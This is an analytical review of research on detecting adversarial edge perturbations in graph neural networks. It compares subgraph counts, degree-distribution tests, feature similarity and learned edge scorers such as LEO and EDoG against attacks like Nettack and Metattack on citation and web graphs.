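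These figures are high for attacks that change so little of the graph. They show that successful attacks, at least as Zhu and colleagues ran them, alter the neighbourhoods of the affected nodes in ways a simple classifier can learn.

### How much of the signal comes from subgraph counts

Only some of the 17 attributes are functions of subgraph counts. These include degree and the clustering coefficient, which is the number of triangles containing a node divided by the number of two-edge paths centred on it. They also include the average degree of a node's neighbours, which equals 1 + S(u)/d(u), where d(u) is the degree of node u and S(u) is the number of two-edge paths that start at u. Counts of small subgraphs do not determine closeness or eigenvector centrality, because both depend on the rest of the graph.

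Betweenness matters most because it ranked first in six of the seven experiments with Nettack and Metattack, but only part of it is a count of small subgraphs. If two neighbours s and t of a node have no edge between them, the node lies on one of their c(s,t) shortest paths and gains 1/c(s,t) in betweenness. These gains add up to a weighted count of induced two-edge paths. The rest of the node's betweenness comes from longer paths, and it can grow sharply if a new edge turns the target into a bridge between distant parts of the graph. For example, a paper with only one neighbour has a betweenness of 0, but a single edge to another research field could put it on thousands of shortest paths.

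Degree was among the top four attributes in six of those seven experiments. It is trivially a subgraph count, since it counts edges, but a detector that relies on it doesn't need counts of triangles or four-cycles. Nettack's original experiments allowed as many edits as the target's degree plus two, so a direct attack that only adds edges can more than double that degree.

The Polblogs results support the view better. The clustering coefficient ranked second for Metattack and first for Nettack, so the one-attribute detector for Nettack used only that coefficient. Its accuracy was above 0.75. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference from the citation graphs to density. Polblogs has an average of about 25 edges per node, so suitable low-degree nodes are hard to find, and Nettack instead increases the number of common neighbours.

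The importance ranking could also understate how much subgraph counts contribute. When attributes carry overlapping information, a random forest splits the importance among them, and betweenness overlaps heavily with degree. A forest trained only on degree, clustering coefficient and average neighbour degree might do nearly as well as the published forests. The experiments did not test this, because they compared the top-ranked attributes with the full set.

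Some evidence points the other way. As Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, Zügner and Günnemann compared the edges that Metattack inserted with the original ones and found no significant difference in shortest-path lengths, edge betweenness or node degree. Both findings can be true, because an inserted edge may look ordinary among thousands of others and still change the node it touches. If so, it would be better to compare each node with its own past, which a defender can't do without an earlier copy of the graph.

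### Why the accuracy figures are probably too high

Zhu and colleagues kept only attacks that fooled the target model, saying that these show the attack patterns more clearly. The choice is defensible, since a defender may care mostly about successful attacks. But it also makes detection easier, because attacks succeed more often on low-degree nodes, whose counts change most in relative terms.

The effect is most extreme for GradArgmax. Zhu and colleagues allowed it to delete only two edges, and on the three citation graphs most of the attacked nodes ended up isolated. An isolated node has no neighbours, triangles or paths, so almost any attribute would identify it. On Polblogs most nodes had too many edges for this to work, and the attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. The accuracy of 0.982 there applies only to those successful attacks. None of the GradArgmax figures are useful evidence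 for subtle changes in subgraph counts.

Accuracy alone also doesn't show how often the forest flags clean nodes. In ten of the eleven experiments, accuracy and AUROC agree to within 0.003, which would happen if the test sets had equal numbers of attacked and clean nodes and the AUROC came from yes-or-no verdicts instead of graded scores. If so, the false-alarm rate can be calculated from the accuracy and the precision, which is the share of flagged nodes that were attacked. For Nettack on Cora, an accuracy of 0.818 and a precision of 0.790 imply that the forest found 87% of the attacked nodes and flagged 23% of the clean ones. At that rate, if the attacker had targeted one paper in the whole of Cora, the forest would flag about 620 others. For Metattack, the same calculation gives a false-alarm rate of about 3%, which is far more usable, particularly since Metattack affects many nodes at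 once.

The forests also learned from labelled examples of attacks, so they probably would not detect a type of attack missing from those examples. Zhu and colleagues trained another random forest to tell the three attacks apart, and it reached an AUROC of 0.93 on Citeseer, 0.92 on Cora and 0.98 on Polblogs. This is good evidence that each attack leaves its own mark, but it makes a mark common to all attacks less likely. For example, Nettack tended to raise the target's degree, while GradArgmax with two deletions could only lower it. A forest that has learned to flag nodes with a high degree would not flag an isolated node on that basis.

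### Subgraph networks

Whole-graph classification needs a different kind of detector because the defender has to decide whether an entire graph, such as a molecule or a small social network, is genuine or has been altered by an attacker. *Adversarial Detection on Graph Structured Data* (2020) proposed a detector for this setting, which its authors believed to be the first. The detector uses subgraph networks, which Xuan, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Subgraph Networks with Application to Structural Feature Space Expansion* (2019) to improve network classification.

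A subgraph network turns small patterns into nodes. In the first-order version, every edge of the original graph becomes a node, and two nodes are joined if their edges share an endpoint. In the second-order version, every two-edge path becomes a node, and two nodes are joined if their paths share an edge. A detector can extract features from the original graph and both derived graphs.

The construction magnifies edits. Take the five-node graph from before, a clique on a, b, c and d with e attached to d, and add the edge between a and e:

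| Quantity | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges in the original graph | 7 | 8 | 14% |
| Edges in the first-order network | 15 | 19 | 27% |
| Edges in the second-order network | 51 | 73 | 43% |

The middle row is the number of two-edge paths, since each pair of edges that share an end forms one. The last row counts pairs of two-edge paths that share an edge. Both totals depend only on the degrees of the nodes at the ends of each edge, but the derived networks also record how the patterns connect, which is lost in a plain count. In *Sampling Subgraph Network with Application to Graph Classification*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) criticise earlier work on motifs for neglecting these connections.

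*Adversarial Detection on Graph Structured Data* tested the approach on five real-world datasets against three kinds of attack, and reports that subgraph networks made the attacked graphs easier to distinguish. It also combines detectors into a joint detector for more complicated or unknown attacks, which addresses a weakness of the forests in DeepInsight. These results give some support to the broader claim that attacks disturb local structure, but less to the use of counts specifically, because the detector's input includes much more than the number of copies of each pattern.

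The second-order network also magnifies ordinary differences between clean graphs, such as two molecules that differ by one edge. It helps the defender only if it magnifies the attacker's edits more. Running time is another obstacle, since a node with 100 neighbours is the centre of 4,950 two-edge paths, and each becomes a node in the second-order network. Wang and colleagues cut the running time by two orders of magnitude by sampling parts of the graph.

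A later detector for whole graphs gives some reason to doubt simple structural scores. In *Conformalized Adversarial Attack Detection for Graph Neural Networks*, Ennadir, Alkhatib and colleagues (2023) wanted a score for how far a suspect graph departs from a collection of clean ones. They considered degree, closeness and betweenness centrality, along with graph kernels, which compare two graphs by features such as random walks. These scores had limited effectiveness in their experiments, so they instead trained a graph neural network to separate clean graphs from randomly perturbed copies. This is only indirect evidence about subgraph counts, because they did not single out triangle or motif counts. By contrast, degree and betweenness were among the best attributes in DeepInsight, where labelled attacks were available for training.

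### The missing measurements

Few studies have directly measured small subgraphs before and after an attack, and work from 2025 and 2026 has added little. DeepInsight records changes in clustering coefficients but does not count four-cycles, cliques or longer paths. The gap is notable because network biologists already have tools that compute 73 orbit counts for each node.

An informative experiment would run each attack on several graphs, with budgets from one edge upwards, and record the orbit counts of every affected node, including those where the attack failed. It would then compare the changes in these counts with the spread among clean nodes of the same degree. The comparison must hold degree fixed because a target that gains five neighbours will also gain two-edge paths and stars, whatever the attack. If the orbit counts still separated attacked nodes from clean ones, they would contain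 information that a degree check misses.

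## The case that small attacks disappear in whole-graph statistics

Whole-graph statistics were first used in this field to limit the attacker. Nettack rejects edits that shift the degree distribution too far. Zügner and colleagues added this limit because they thought an edge budget alone might not keep the altered graph realistic, especially if a difficult target required many edits. They chose the degree distribution, reasoning that two graphs with very different degree distributions are easy to tell apart.

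Two graphs can have identical degree distributions and share hardly any edges, so matching distributions don't show that the graphs are the same. This is one reason to think small attacks disappear in whole-graph statistics. Another is that a few edits touch only a few nodes, so they barely change a statistic computed over thousands. An attacker who knows which statistic is used can choose edits that change it even less.

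### Nettack's test of the degree distribution

In many real networks, the share of nodes with degree d falls roughly as d^(−α), which is called a power law. Nettack's test checks whether the original and altered degrees could come from the same power law. It uses only nodes whose degree is at least some cut-off d_min. If n nodes qualify, the estimated exponent is

α ≈ 1 + n / Σ log( d_i / (d_min − ½) ),

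and the log-likelihood of their degrees is approximately

ℓ = n log(α − 1) + n(α − 1) log d_min − α Σ log d_i.

(Zügner and colleagues print a plus sign before the last term. This looks like a slip, because it would make high degrees more likely than low ones.)

The test computes ℓ for the original degrees, for the altered degrees and for the two sets pooled, each with its own estimate of α. The statistic is

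Λ = 2(ℓ_original + ℓ_altered − ℓ_pooled).

Λ is close to zero when one exponent fits both graphs. For large independent samples from the same power law, Λ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so a conventional test at the 5% level rejects the hypothesis of a shared exponent when Λ exceeds 3.84.

Nettack's limit is 0.004, which corresponds to a critical p-value of 0.95. Zügner and colleagues chose this p-value because they reasoned that someone looking for tampering would worry more about missing an attack than about raising a false alarm. Two independent samples from the same power law would fail this test 95% of the time, so it constrains an attacker tightly but would raise too many false alarms for a defender to use.

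An attack on a single node can stay within even this limit. Suppose that n = 2,000 nodes qualify and that the average of log(d/(d_min − ½)) is 0.8. If an attack changes that average by a small fraction ε, Λ is about nε²/2. Linking a target of degree four to three other nodes of degree four adds log(7/4) + 3 log(5/4), or about 1.23, to the original sum of 1,600. This gives ε ≈ 0.0008 and Λ ≈ 0.0006, which is well within Nettack's limit and thousands of times smaller than the conventional threshold.

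The constraint also barely weakens the attack. Λ rose as Nettack made more unconstrained edits, but Nettack still succeeded under the constraint. Zügner and Günnemann imposed the same constraint on Metattack and found that it did not significantly reduce the damage on Citeseer. The table gives the share of nodes that a GCN misclassified after Metattack with the constraint in force. Cora-ML is another citation graph, with 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges.

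| Attack rate | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 16.6% | 28.5% | 6.4% |
| 1% | 17.0% | 29.2% | 11.4% |
| 5% | 24.5% | 34.6% | 22.5% |
| 10% | 34.5% | 38.6% | 26.1% |

At a 5% attack rate, Metattack raised the error rate on Cora-ML by almost half, while the node degrees still passed a test far stricter than the usual one. At 1%, it did almost no damage on the citation graphs. A statistic that misses a 5% attack on the whole of Cora-ML therefore has a real problem, but missing a 1% attack matters little.

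Nettack is still in common use, and Ngo and colleagues included it in their 2026 benchmark. Its degree test cannot guarantee stealth, though some researchers still treat it as a guarantee. Goel, Moriano and colleagues (2025), in *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks*, describe Nettack as virtually undetectable because its changes are so small, and present the degree test as a further safeguard against detection. But the test's statistic, Λ, depends on the degrees only through the number of qualifying nodes and the sum of their log degrees, so it contains no information about triangles and little about the shape of the degree distribution.

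### Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests over all nodes

*Structack* (2021) added a statistic based on triangles, the clustering coefficient. The Structack attack joins nodes that typically have few edges and few common neighbours, so the paper predicted that it would shift the degree distribution and change these nodes' clustering coefficients. It proposed one Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the degree distribution and another on the distribution of clustering coefficients, and counted an attack as unnoticeable only if neither test rejects.

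A third version, which Jo and colleagues attribute to Yongqiang Chen and others, uses node features. It computes the cosine similarity between each node's features and a degree-weighted sum of its neighbours' features, then compares the distributions of these similarities before and after the attack. This is a natural check for attacks that join dissimilar nodes, though it isn't a subgraph count.

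On Cora, these tests reject only when the statistic D exceeds about 0.037, which requires the number of nodes at or below some value to change by about 100 out of 2,708. Each edit changes the degrees of only two nodes, so Δ edits to a graph of n nodes can produce a D of at most 2Δ/n for the degree distribution. The degree test therefore cannot reject until the attacker has made about 50 edits, or 1% of Cora's edges, wherever the edits are. Five edits give a D of at most 0.0037, a tenth of the threshold.

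In practice an attacker can usually make many more than 50 edits, because the affected nodes' degrees do not all cross the same value. A node whose degree goes from 2 to 3 changes only the cumulative share of nodes with degree 2 or less. Adding 264 random edges to Cora, a 5% attack rate, gives about 18% of the nodes at least one new edge. If a fifth of all nodes had degree 2, about 3.5% of the nodes would move from degree 2 to a higher degree, and a few more would jump from 1 to 3. So even random edits, which are not chosen to evade the test, would only just reach the threshold.

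The clustering coefficient can be even less sensitive. An edge added between two random nodes in Cora usually completes no triangles, so an endpoint that was in no triangles before keeps a coefficient of 0.

The strength of this argument depends on the size of the graph. The threshold for D shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but a fixed attack rate produces roughly the same D in a large graph as in a small one with similar structure. In a graph with 100 times as many nodes as Cora, the threshold would be 0.0037, and adding 5% more edges at random would produce a D about ten times that. But five edits would be even harder to detect than on Cora, because their largest possible D would be a hundredth of the threshold instead of a tenth. The argument is therefore strongest for attacks on single nodes in large graphs. The claim that changes to a few per cent of edges go unnoticed depends partly on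 the graph being as small as Cora.

### Metattack's edges looked ordinary

Zügner and Günnemann looked for a pattern in Metattack's edits. If they had found one, an attacker could have used it to skip the compute-intensive gradient calculation, and a defender could have looked for it. On Cora-ML, about 81% of the changes were edge insertions, and 71% of all changes were insertions between nodes of different classes. But DICE also inserts edges between classes and does much less damage, so these insertions alone do not explain why Metattack works.

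Edge betweenness, node degree and the shortest-path length between two nodes before Metattack joined them did not clearly distinguish the inserted edges either. Metattack had only a slight tendency to join low-degree nodes that were farther apart than average.

This negative result is useful, and it comes from researchers who wanted a positive one, but it is weaker than it first appears. Metattack ran under the degree constraint, which may partly explain why the degrees looked normal. The path-length test has a more serious limitation, because it compared the inserted edges with all pairs of nodes rather than with pairs that were already joined. It shows that the pairs Metattack joined resemble random pairs, which in a citation graph like Cora have far fewer common neighbours than the two ends of an existing edge. An inserted edge could therefore look ordinary in this test and still stand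 out in a count of common neighbours.

### Attacks designed around the statistic

The best evidence for this view comes from two experiments by Jo and colleagues. They tested four statistics as noticeability scores: three Kolmogorov-Smirnov D statistics (for degrees, clustering coefficients and feature similarity) and the likelihood-ratio statistic Λ for degrees. A higher score means a larger difference between the original and the attacked graph.

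The first experiment applied PGD to Cora at attack rates of 4%, 8%, 12%, 16% and 20%. It also included an adaptive attack for each rate and statistic. The adaptive attack started with four times as many candidate edges as it needed and selected among them to keep the score low. The experiment compared the scores and classifier accuracy under the two attacks.

The adaptive attacks cut the scores by 64% to 100%, and by at least 97% for three of the four statistics, while attack performance fell by at most 2 percentage points. For the clustering coefficient and Λ, the adaptive attacks did more damage than the originals. Many different sets of edges probably harm the classifier about equally, so an attacker loses little by avoiding the conspicuous ones. If so, limiting one of these statistics does little to protect the classifier.

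The second experiment measured how large an adaptive attack must be for a test to detect it. Jo and colleagues used PGD to generate a pool of candidate edges equal to 20% of Cora's edges, then added them one at a time in an order chosen to keep the score low. The score stayed near zero up to an attack rate of about 5% to 12%, depending on the statistic. None of the four statistics reached significance at the 5% level until the rate exceeded 10%, which on Cora means more than 500 added edges. For comparison, a 10% Metattack doubled the GCN's error rate on Cora-ML.

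Jo and colleagues also ran adaptive PGD attacks on six graphs, including a social network and two networks of Wikipedia pages. At an attack rate of 2%, the four statistics did not reveal the attack in most cases. The results are therefore less likely to be specific to Cora.

### What the two experiments leave open

The second experiment used only adaptive attacks, so its 10% figure doesn't apply to ordinary ones. The rough calculation above for random additions puts the point at which an ordinary attack becomes visible nearer 5% for the degree test on Cora. Defenders would therefore do better against an attacker who doesn't know about the test than the experiment suggests.

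The figure also depends on the size of the pool of candidate edges. At an attack rate of 20%, the attacker has used every candidate, so the adaptive attack and the original one contain the same edges. Some of the rise in the scores above 10% may reflect a shortage of inconspicuous candidates, and if so, a larger pool would have kept the attack hidden at higher attack rates. The adaptive attacks could only add edges, and an attacker who could also delete some might offset part of the change in degrees.

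Other features of the design favoured the attacker. In these two experiments, each adaptive attack had to keep down only one statistic, whereas a defender can run several tests at once, as *Structack* proposed. For Λ, the significance threshold was the conventional 3.84, roughly a thousand times Nettack's own limit. A value of 0.1 would look like zero on a plot that includes this threshold, yet Nettack would reject an edit that produced it.

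A larger gap is that neither experiment tested total triangle counts, four-cycles, cliques or a joint vector of several counts. Two of the four statistics are functions of degree and a third concerns features, so only the clustering coefficient involves triangles. An attacker who can keep one distribution nearly constant may be unable to do the same for several counts at once, and how many can be held fixed is a separate mathematical question.

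*Node Injection for Class-specific Network Poisoning* (2023) reports total triangle counts for two attacks that add new nodes to a graph. The totals rose as the attacker injected more nodes, but only slightly in most cases, and the exponent of the degree distribution stayed about the same. The paper attributes this to the very small attack budget. These measurements fit the view that small attacks barely change whole-graph totals, but the paper reports no significance test, so they do not show whether a defender could have detected the increase.

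### GraphCloak and off-the-shelf anomaly detectors

A general anomaly detector might find what a simple statistic misses. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *GRAPHCLOAK* on collections of small graphs, where the task is to classify each whole graph. A data owner uses GraphCloak to alter training graphs so that a model trained on them without permission performs badly on clean ones. One version adds and deletes edges, another changes only node features, and a third inserts a small subgraph that is the same for every graph in a class.

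On IMDB-BINARY, a set of 1,000 small social networks, adversarial edge changes lowered a GCN's accuracy from 78.3% to 69.7%, while random edits lowered it to 73.0%. The average number of edges fell by only 0.9% and the density by 1.4%. The table gives outlier scores from seven existing anomaly detectors, with higher scores for more anomalous graphs.

| Detector | Clean | Edges changed | Features changed | Subgraph inserted |
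|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANOMALOUS | 0.504 | 0.527 | 0.325 | 0.339 |
| AnomalyDAE | 35.94 | 32.24 | 32.51 | 32.36 |
| CoLA | −6.24 | −6.36 | −3.85 | −4.21 |
| CONAD | 3.145 | 3.137 | 3.315 | 3.245 |
| DOMINANT | 3.145 | 3.124 | 3.312 | 3.246 |
| OCGNN | −0.041 | −0.049 | −0.030 | −0.045 |
| Radar | 0.485 | 0.492 | 0.327 | 0.337 |

Liu and colleagues concluded that most of the detectors were ineffective, and that most gave the graphs lower anomaly scores after the feature changes. The second conclusion seems to rest on a misreading of negative numbers. CoLA's score rose from −6.24 to −3.85, but they reported the change as a 38% fall. In the raw scores, four of the seven detectors scored the graphs with altered features as more anomalous than the clean ones.

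The conclusion is better supported for edge changes, which matter more here. Only ANOMALOUS and Radar gave graphs with changed edges a higher score, and the increase was less than 5%. But these are single scores for a whole dataset, not detection rates. Without the spread of scores among clean graphs, we can't tell whether a 5% rise is noise or a clear signal.

GraphCloak is only indirect evidence about subgraph counts, because the detectors don't test triangle or clique counts, and the only structural statistics Liu and colleagues compared were the number of edges and the density. It would be particularly interesting to test counts on the inserted subgraphs, since each class has its own repeated pattern. But the average graph in IMDB-BINARY has 97 edges and only about 20 nodes, so it may already contain many copies of any pattern that small.

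### Is averaging to blame?

Defenders of subgraph counts can reply that these failures come from averaging over the whole graph, and that the counts still contain the information. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two lists of values but ignores which node each value belongs to. In the earlier example, five links to unrelated papers cut a target's clustering coefficient from 1/2 to 1/12. This changes only one of the 2,708 values in the list, and if another node's coefficient rose from 1/12 to 1/2, the two changes would cancel.

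Good evidence supports part of this reply. Zhu and colleagues found clear changes in degrees and common neighbours around Nettack's targets. Jo and colleagues also scored individual edges by logistic regression, using degrees and clustering coefficients. For PGD at an attack rate of 10%, the AUROC on Cora was 0.74 with degrees and 0.63 with clustering coefficients. On Squirrel, a much denser network of Wikipedia pages, the figures were 0.95 and 0.96.

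So the same statistics can help identify individual adversarial edges, weakly on Cora and strongly on Squirrel. The comparison is not quite fair to the whole-graph tests, because the attacks in the edge-scoring experiment were not adaptive. The results also vary by attack. For Metattack on Citeseer, the degree-based score did slightly worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.46. Jo and colleagues instead trained a model to score edges rather than rely on a fixed statistic.

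Testing individual nodes also raises more false alarms than testing the whole graph. One test per graph at the 5% level gives a false alarm for one clean graph in twenty, but running a test at that level on every node of Cora would flag about 135 clean nodes. To restore the one-in-twenty rate per graph, the defender could divide the level by the number of nodes, to about 0.00002 per node. A paper with nine neighbours and a clustering coefficient of 1/12 is probably much more common than that.

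## The case for scoring single edges and nodes instead

A defender who ranks edges doesn't need a significance test for each one. The defender can sort Cora's edges from most to least suspicious, then inspect the first 50 or delete them before training. Some of those edges will be clean, but the defender decides how many such false alarms to tolerate.

The main argument for scoring single edges and nodes is that an attack leaves local evidence. The endpoints of an added edge can have as few common neighbours in a graph of two million nodes as in one of two thousand, but the edge's effect on a whole-graph distribution shrinks as the graph grows. Node features also provide evidence that subgraph counts don't contain. If an edge joins a paper on genetics to one on robot navigation, the words in the two papers may be better evidence of tampering than a missing triangle. On this view, a detector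 should use both features and structure to measure how well each edge or node fits its surroundings.

### Common neighbours and shared words

The simplest structural score for an edge between u and v is c(u,v), the number of triangles that contain it. The fewer there are, the more suspicious the edge. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Graph Data*, used features instead. If each feature records whether a word occurs in a paper, the Jaccard similarity of two papers is

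J(u,v) = (number of words in both papers) / (number of words in at least one of them).

In the earlier five-node graph, a, b, c and d form a clique and e is connected only to d. Suppose an attacker joins a to a sixth paper, f, which comes from another field and had no links to the other five. The word counts below are invented.

| Edge | Origin | Common neighbours | Words in both | Words in at least one | Jaccard similarity |
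|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a–b | clean | 2 | 3 | 8 | 0.38 |
| d–e | clean | 0 | 2 | 7 | 0.29 |
| a–f | attacker | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 |

The attacker's edge between a and f closes no triangle, but neither does the clean edge between d and e, so both have a common-neighbour score of zero. Their Jaccard similarities differ because d and e share two words while a and f share none.

Wu and colleagues found that attacks tend to connect a target to nodes with very different features. In one example, Nettack attacked a paper with three neighbours. It deleted an edge to a paper whose similarity to the target was 0.113, and added edges to two papers that shared no words with the target. An edge score could flag only the two additions.

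Their defence removes every edge with a similarity of zero before training. Accuracy on clean graphs hardly changed, going from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora and from 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer. (They call the first graph Cora-ML, but its size matches Cora.) They also attacked 40 nodes in each graph with Nettack. The defence raised the number of these nodes that the GCN classified correctly from 1 to 24 on Cora and from 1 to 31 on Citeseer.

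An attacker who knows this rule can get around it by joining only papers that share a word. *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested the Jaccard defence against several adaptive poisoning attacks on Cora. Its score summarises accuracy over a range of attack budgets, with 0 for a model that ignores the edges and 1 for perfect accuracy. The defence scored 0.36 against an attack designed for an undefended GCN, but 0.23 against one designed for the defence. It scored 0.13 against an attack designed for GNNGuard, which also relies on feature similarity, lower than the undefended GCN's 0.20 against the same attack.

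### Why clean edges often close no triangle

Common neighbours are a weak score in a sparse graph even if the attacker never closes a triangle. Suppose a share z of the clean edges also closes none. An inserted edge then ties with those edges and looks more suspicious than all the others. Counting a tie as half a success, the AUROC is

(1 − z) + z/2 = 1 − z/2.

If 40% of clean edges are in no triangle, the AUROC can't exceed 0.8. A defender who removed every edge that is in no triangle would also delete 40% of the clean edges.

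The share z depends heavily on degree. Suppose each of u's other neighbours is independently joined to v with probability 0.2. The edge between u and v then closes no triangle with probability 0.8^(d(u)−1), which is 51% if u has degree 4, about the average on Cora, and 1.4% if u has degree 20.

In *EDoG*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022) measured how well common neighbours detect an attack that adds a single edge. On Cora the AUROC was 0.77. By the formula above, this means that at most 46% of the clean edges are in no triangle, and exactly 46% if no inserted edge closed a triangle. On Citeseer the AUROC was only 0.31. It would have been at least 0.5 if no inserted edge had closed a triangle, so some must have done so. They attacked only ten nodes per graph in this test, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the Citeseer result is a clear counterexample to the assumption that attack edges avoid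 triangles.

### How LEO learns to score edges

Jo and colleagues proposed a learned scorer, LEO, which combines features and structure and needs no clean copy of the graph. It estimates how likely each pair of nodes is to be an original edge, so attack edges should get low scores. It has three modules:

- a graph neural network that runs on the suspect graph and produces a vector for each node
- a second graph neural network that first infers a new graph, then passes messages along its edges instead of the suspect ones
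- a direct measure of the similarity between two nodes, such as the cosine similarity of their features

The first two modules turn a pair of node vectors into a score between 0 and 1. The final score is a weighted average,

f(u,v) = w₁s₁(u,v) + w₂s₂(u,v) + w₃s₃(u,v),

where the weights add up to 1 and LEO computes them separately for each pair. If the attacker has corrupted the edges around a node, LEO can give more weight to feature similarity there.

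LEO trains on every edge in the suspect graph as a positive example and an equal number of random unjoined pairs of nodes as negative examples. The positive examples include the attacker's edges, which make up 528 of 5,806 edges (9%) on Cora when an attack only adds edges at a rate of 10%. LEO therefore drops the lowest-scoring positive examples in each round and trains on the rest. It doesn't filter the negative examples, because edges that the attacker deleted make up a tiny share of all unjoined pairs.

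This amounts to learning how real edges differ from random pairs, which suits attacks that join unrelated nodes. The filtering is risky because LEO uses its own scores to choose which edges to drop. If it has already learned to give the attacker's edges high scores, it will keep them and drop unusual clean edges instead.

Jo and colleagues compared LEO with eleven other scorers at an attack rate of 10%. The table gives the AUROC of LEO and three simpler scorers. Two are logistic regressions, one on degree and the other on clustering coefficient. The third, "cosine", is the similarity of the two nodes' features. Chameleon and Squirrel are both networks of Wikipedia pages. Structack could not add enough edges to Squirrel to reach the 10% rate.

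| Graph | Attack | Clustering coefficient | Degree | Cosine | LEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Random | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Cora | DICE | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Cora | PGD | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Cora | Structack | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Cora | Metattack | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Chameleon | Random | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| Chameleon | DICE | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
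| Chameleon | PGD | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Chameleon | Structack | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Chameleon | Metattack | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Squirrel | Random | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Squirrel | DICE | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| Squirrel | PGD | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Squirrel | Metattack | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.97 |

Across the six graphs in the study, LEO had the highest AUROC in 23 of 28 cases. On Cora, it clearly beat the clustering coefficient under every attack. Removing the edges that LEO scored lowest also improved the accuracy of classifiers, including some designed to resist attacks.

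These results are good for attacks that change hundreds of edges, but much less useful against an attack on a single node. At an AUROC of 0.9, about 530 of Cora's clean edges rank above a typical inserted edge, so a defender might have to inspect hundreds of edges to find one of five inserted ones.

### When triangles help

The clustering coefficient does much better on Chameleon and Squirrel, where it slightly outscored LEO under PGD. These graphs have average degrees of about 20 and 42, compared with 3.9 for Cora. Clean edges that belong to no triangle should be rarer in such dense graphs, and a node's clustering coefficient is more informative when it is based on hundreds of pairs of neighbours instead of three or four.

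But the degree model did about as well, and in seven of the nine tests on these two graphs it did better. Clean edges tend to touch high-degree nodes (on Cora, the average degree at the end of an edge is about 10.5), and an attacker who picks nodes at random doesn't reproduce this pattern. The clustering coefficient may work on dense graphs partly because it varies with degree, in which case the high figures are weak evidence about triangles themselves.

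Cases where degree fails give better evidence that triangles help. Under Metattack on Citeseer, the clustering coefficient reached an AUROC of 0.71, while degree did slightly worse than chance. On Cora-ML, the clustering coefficient reached 0.78, against 0.65 for degree. The gap was widest under PGD on LastFMAsia, a network of friendships between music listeners, where the clustering coefficient scored 0.70 and degree only 0.25. By degree alone, the attacker's edges there looked more genuine than the clean ones. Triangles therefore seem most useful against attacks that add edges between nodes of ordinary or high degree.

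These comparisons still don't test the most natural triangle score, which is the number of triangles that an edge closes. A clustering coefficient belongs to a node, so a model built on it appears to score an edge by the kind of nodes it joins. The common-neighbour score, c(u,v), does count an edge's triangles, but Xu and colleagues found that it reached an AUROC of only 0.65 on Cora and 0.51 on Citeseer when Metattack added 5% more edges. On a dense graph, it would also need an adjustment for degree, because even random pairs often have common neighbours. The degrees in Squirrel imply an average of at least 0.79 common neighbours per random pair, compared with about 0.01 on Cora.

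Feature similarity has the opposite weakness. It scored 0.80 to 0.84 on Cora but close to chance on Chameleon and Squirrel, where linked pages often belong to different classes. Polblogs has no node features. Zhang and Zitnik's 2020 method GNNGuard can compare two nodes' graphlet degree vectors, which list their orbit counts, in graphs where neighbours need not have similar features. This comparison measures whether the nodes have similar structural roles, so two hubs in distant parts of a graph could look compatible even if they had no common neighbours.

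### Many added edges at one node

Scoring edges one at a time can fail if the attacker adds several to the same node. Xu and colleagues give the example of a node with three neighbours in one class. If the attacker joins the node to one node of another class, the new edge looks out of place. But if the attacker adds three such edges, half of its neighbours now belong to the second class, and each new edge looks normal given the other two.

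Their detector, EDoG, therefore combines three methods. The first predicts links from the output of a GCN and five standard measures, including common neighbours. The second learns to generate small subgraphs one edge at a time, and treats an edge as suspicious if it would be unlikely to generate it. It trains on the two-step neighbourhoods of individual nodes, most of which contain no attack edges if the attack is small. The third looks for edges whose ends have an unusual mix of classes among their neighbours.

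On Cora, for attacks that added edges directly to a target with more than 15 neighbours, the first two methods together had an AUROC of 0.32 and the third had 0.91. For targets with one to five neighbours, the first two together had 0.83 and the third had 0.43. EDoG averages the methods' scores, but includes the third only for edges whose ends have a combined degree above six. Its average AUROC over two citation graphs and a company's private network was 0.86 for single-edge attacks and 0.73 for Metattack.

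A much simpler score came close. The Katz index adds up the walks between two nodes, with less weight for longer ones:

Katz(u,v) = β·W₁(u,v) + β²·W₂(u,v) + β³·W₃(u,v) + …

W_k is the number of walks of k steps and β is a small constant. The second term is β² times the number of common neighbours, so the index extends the common-neighbour score to longer connections. Its average AUROC was 0.85 for single-edge attacks and 0.70 for Metattack. It fell further behind EDoG, at 0.62 to 0.76, when the attacker added several edges directly to the target. In these experiments, learning improved little on a good count of walks except when the attacker concentrated edges on one node.

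Xu and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who ran EDoG on the clean graph and then used only node pairs in the least suspicious quarter. In most cases this restriction cut the attack's success rate by more than half. The attacker didn't update the scores after adding edges, so a stronger adaptive attack may be possible.

### Testing nodes by their neighbours' classes

Another way to deal with many added edges is to test the node they share. In *Comparing and Detecting Adversarial Attacks for Graph Deep Learning*, Zhang, Khan and Coates (2019) compared the class probabilities p and q that a GCN predicts for two nodes. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p·log(p/q), which is zero when the two predictions are identical. One statistic averages this divergence between a node and each of its neighbours, and the other averages it over all pairs of its neighbours.

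Suppose a paper has three neighbours in class A and the attacker adds four in class B, which changes its predicted class to B. If every prediction gives 90% to one class and 10% to the other, the divergence between nodes of different classes is 1.76. The target's predicted class now differs from that of three of its seven neighbours, so the first statistic is 0.75. The second is 1.00, because 12 of the 21 pairs of neighbours have different predicted classes. Both were zero before the attack. The second statistic has the advantage of not depending on the target's prediction, which the attacker has changed. It also did better in the experiments.

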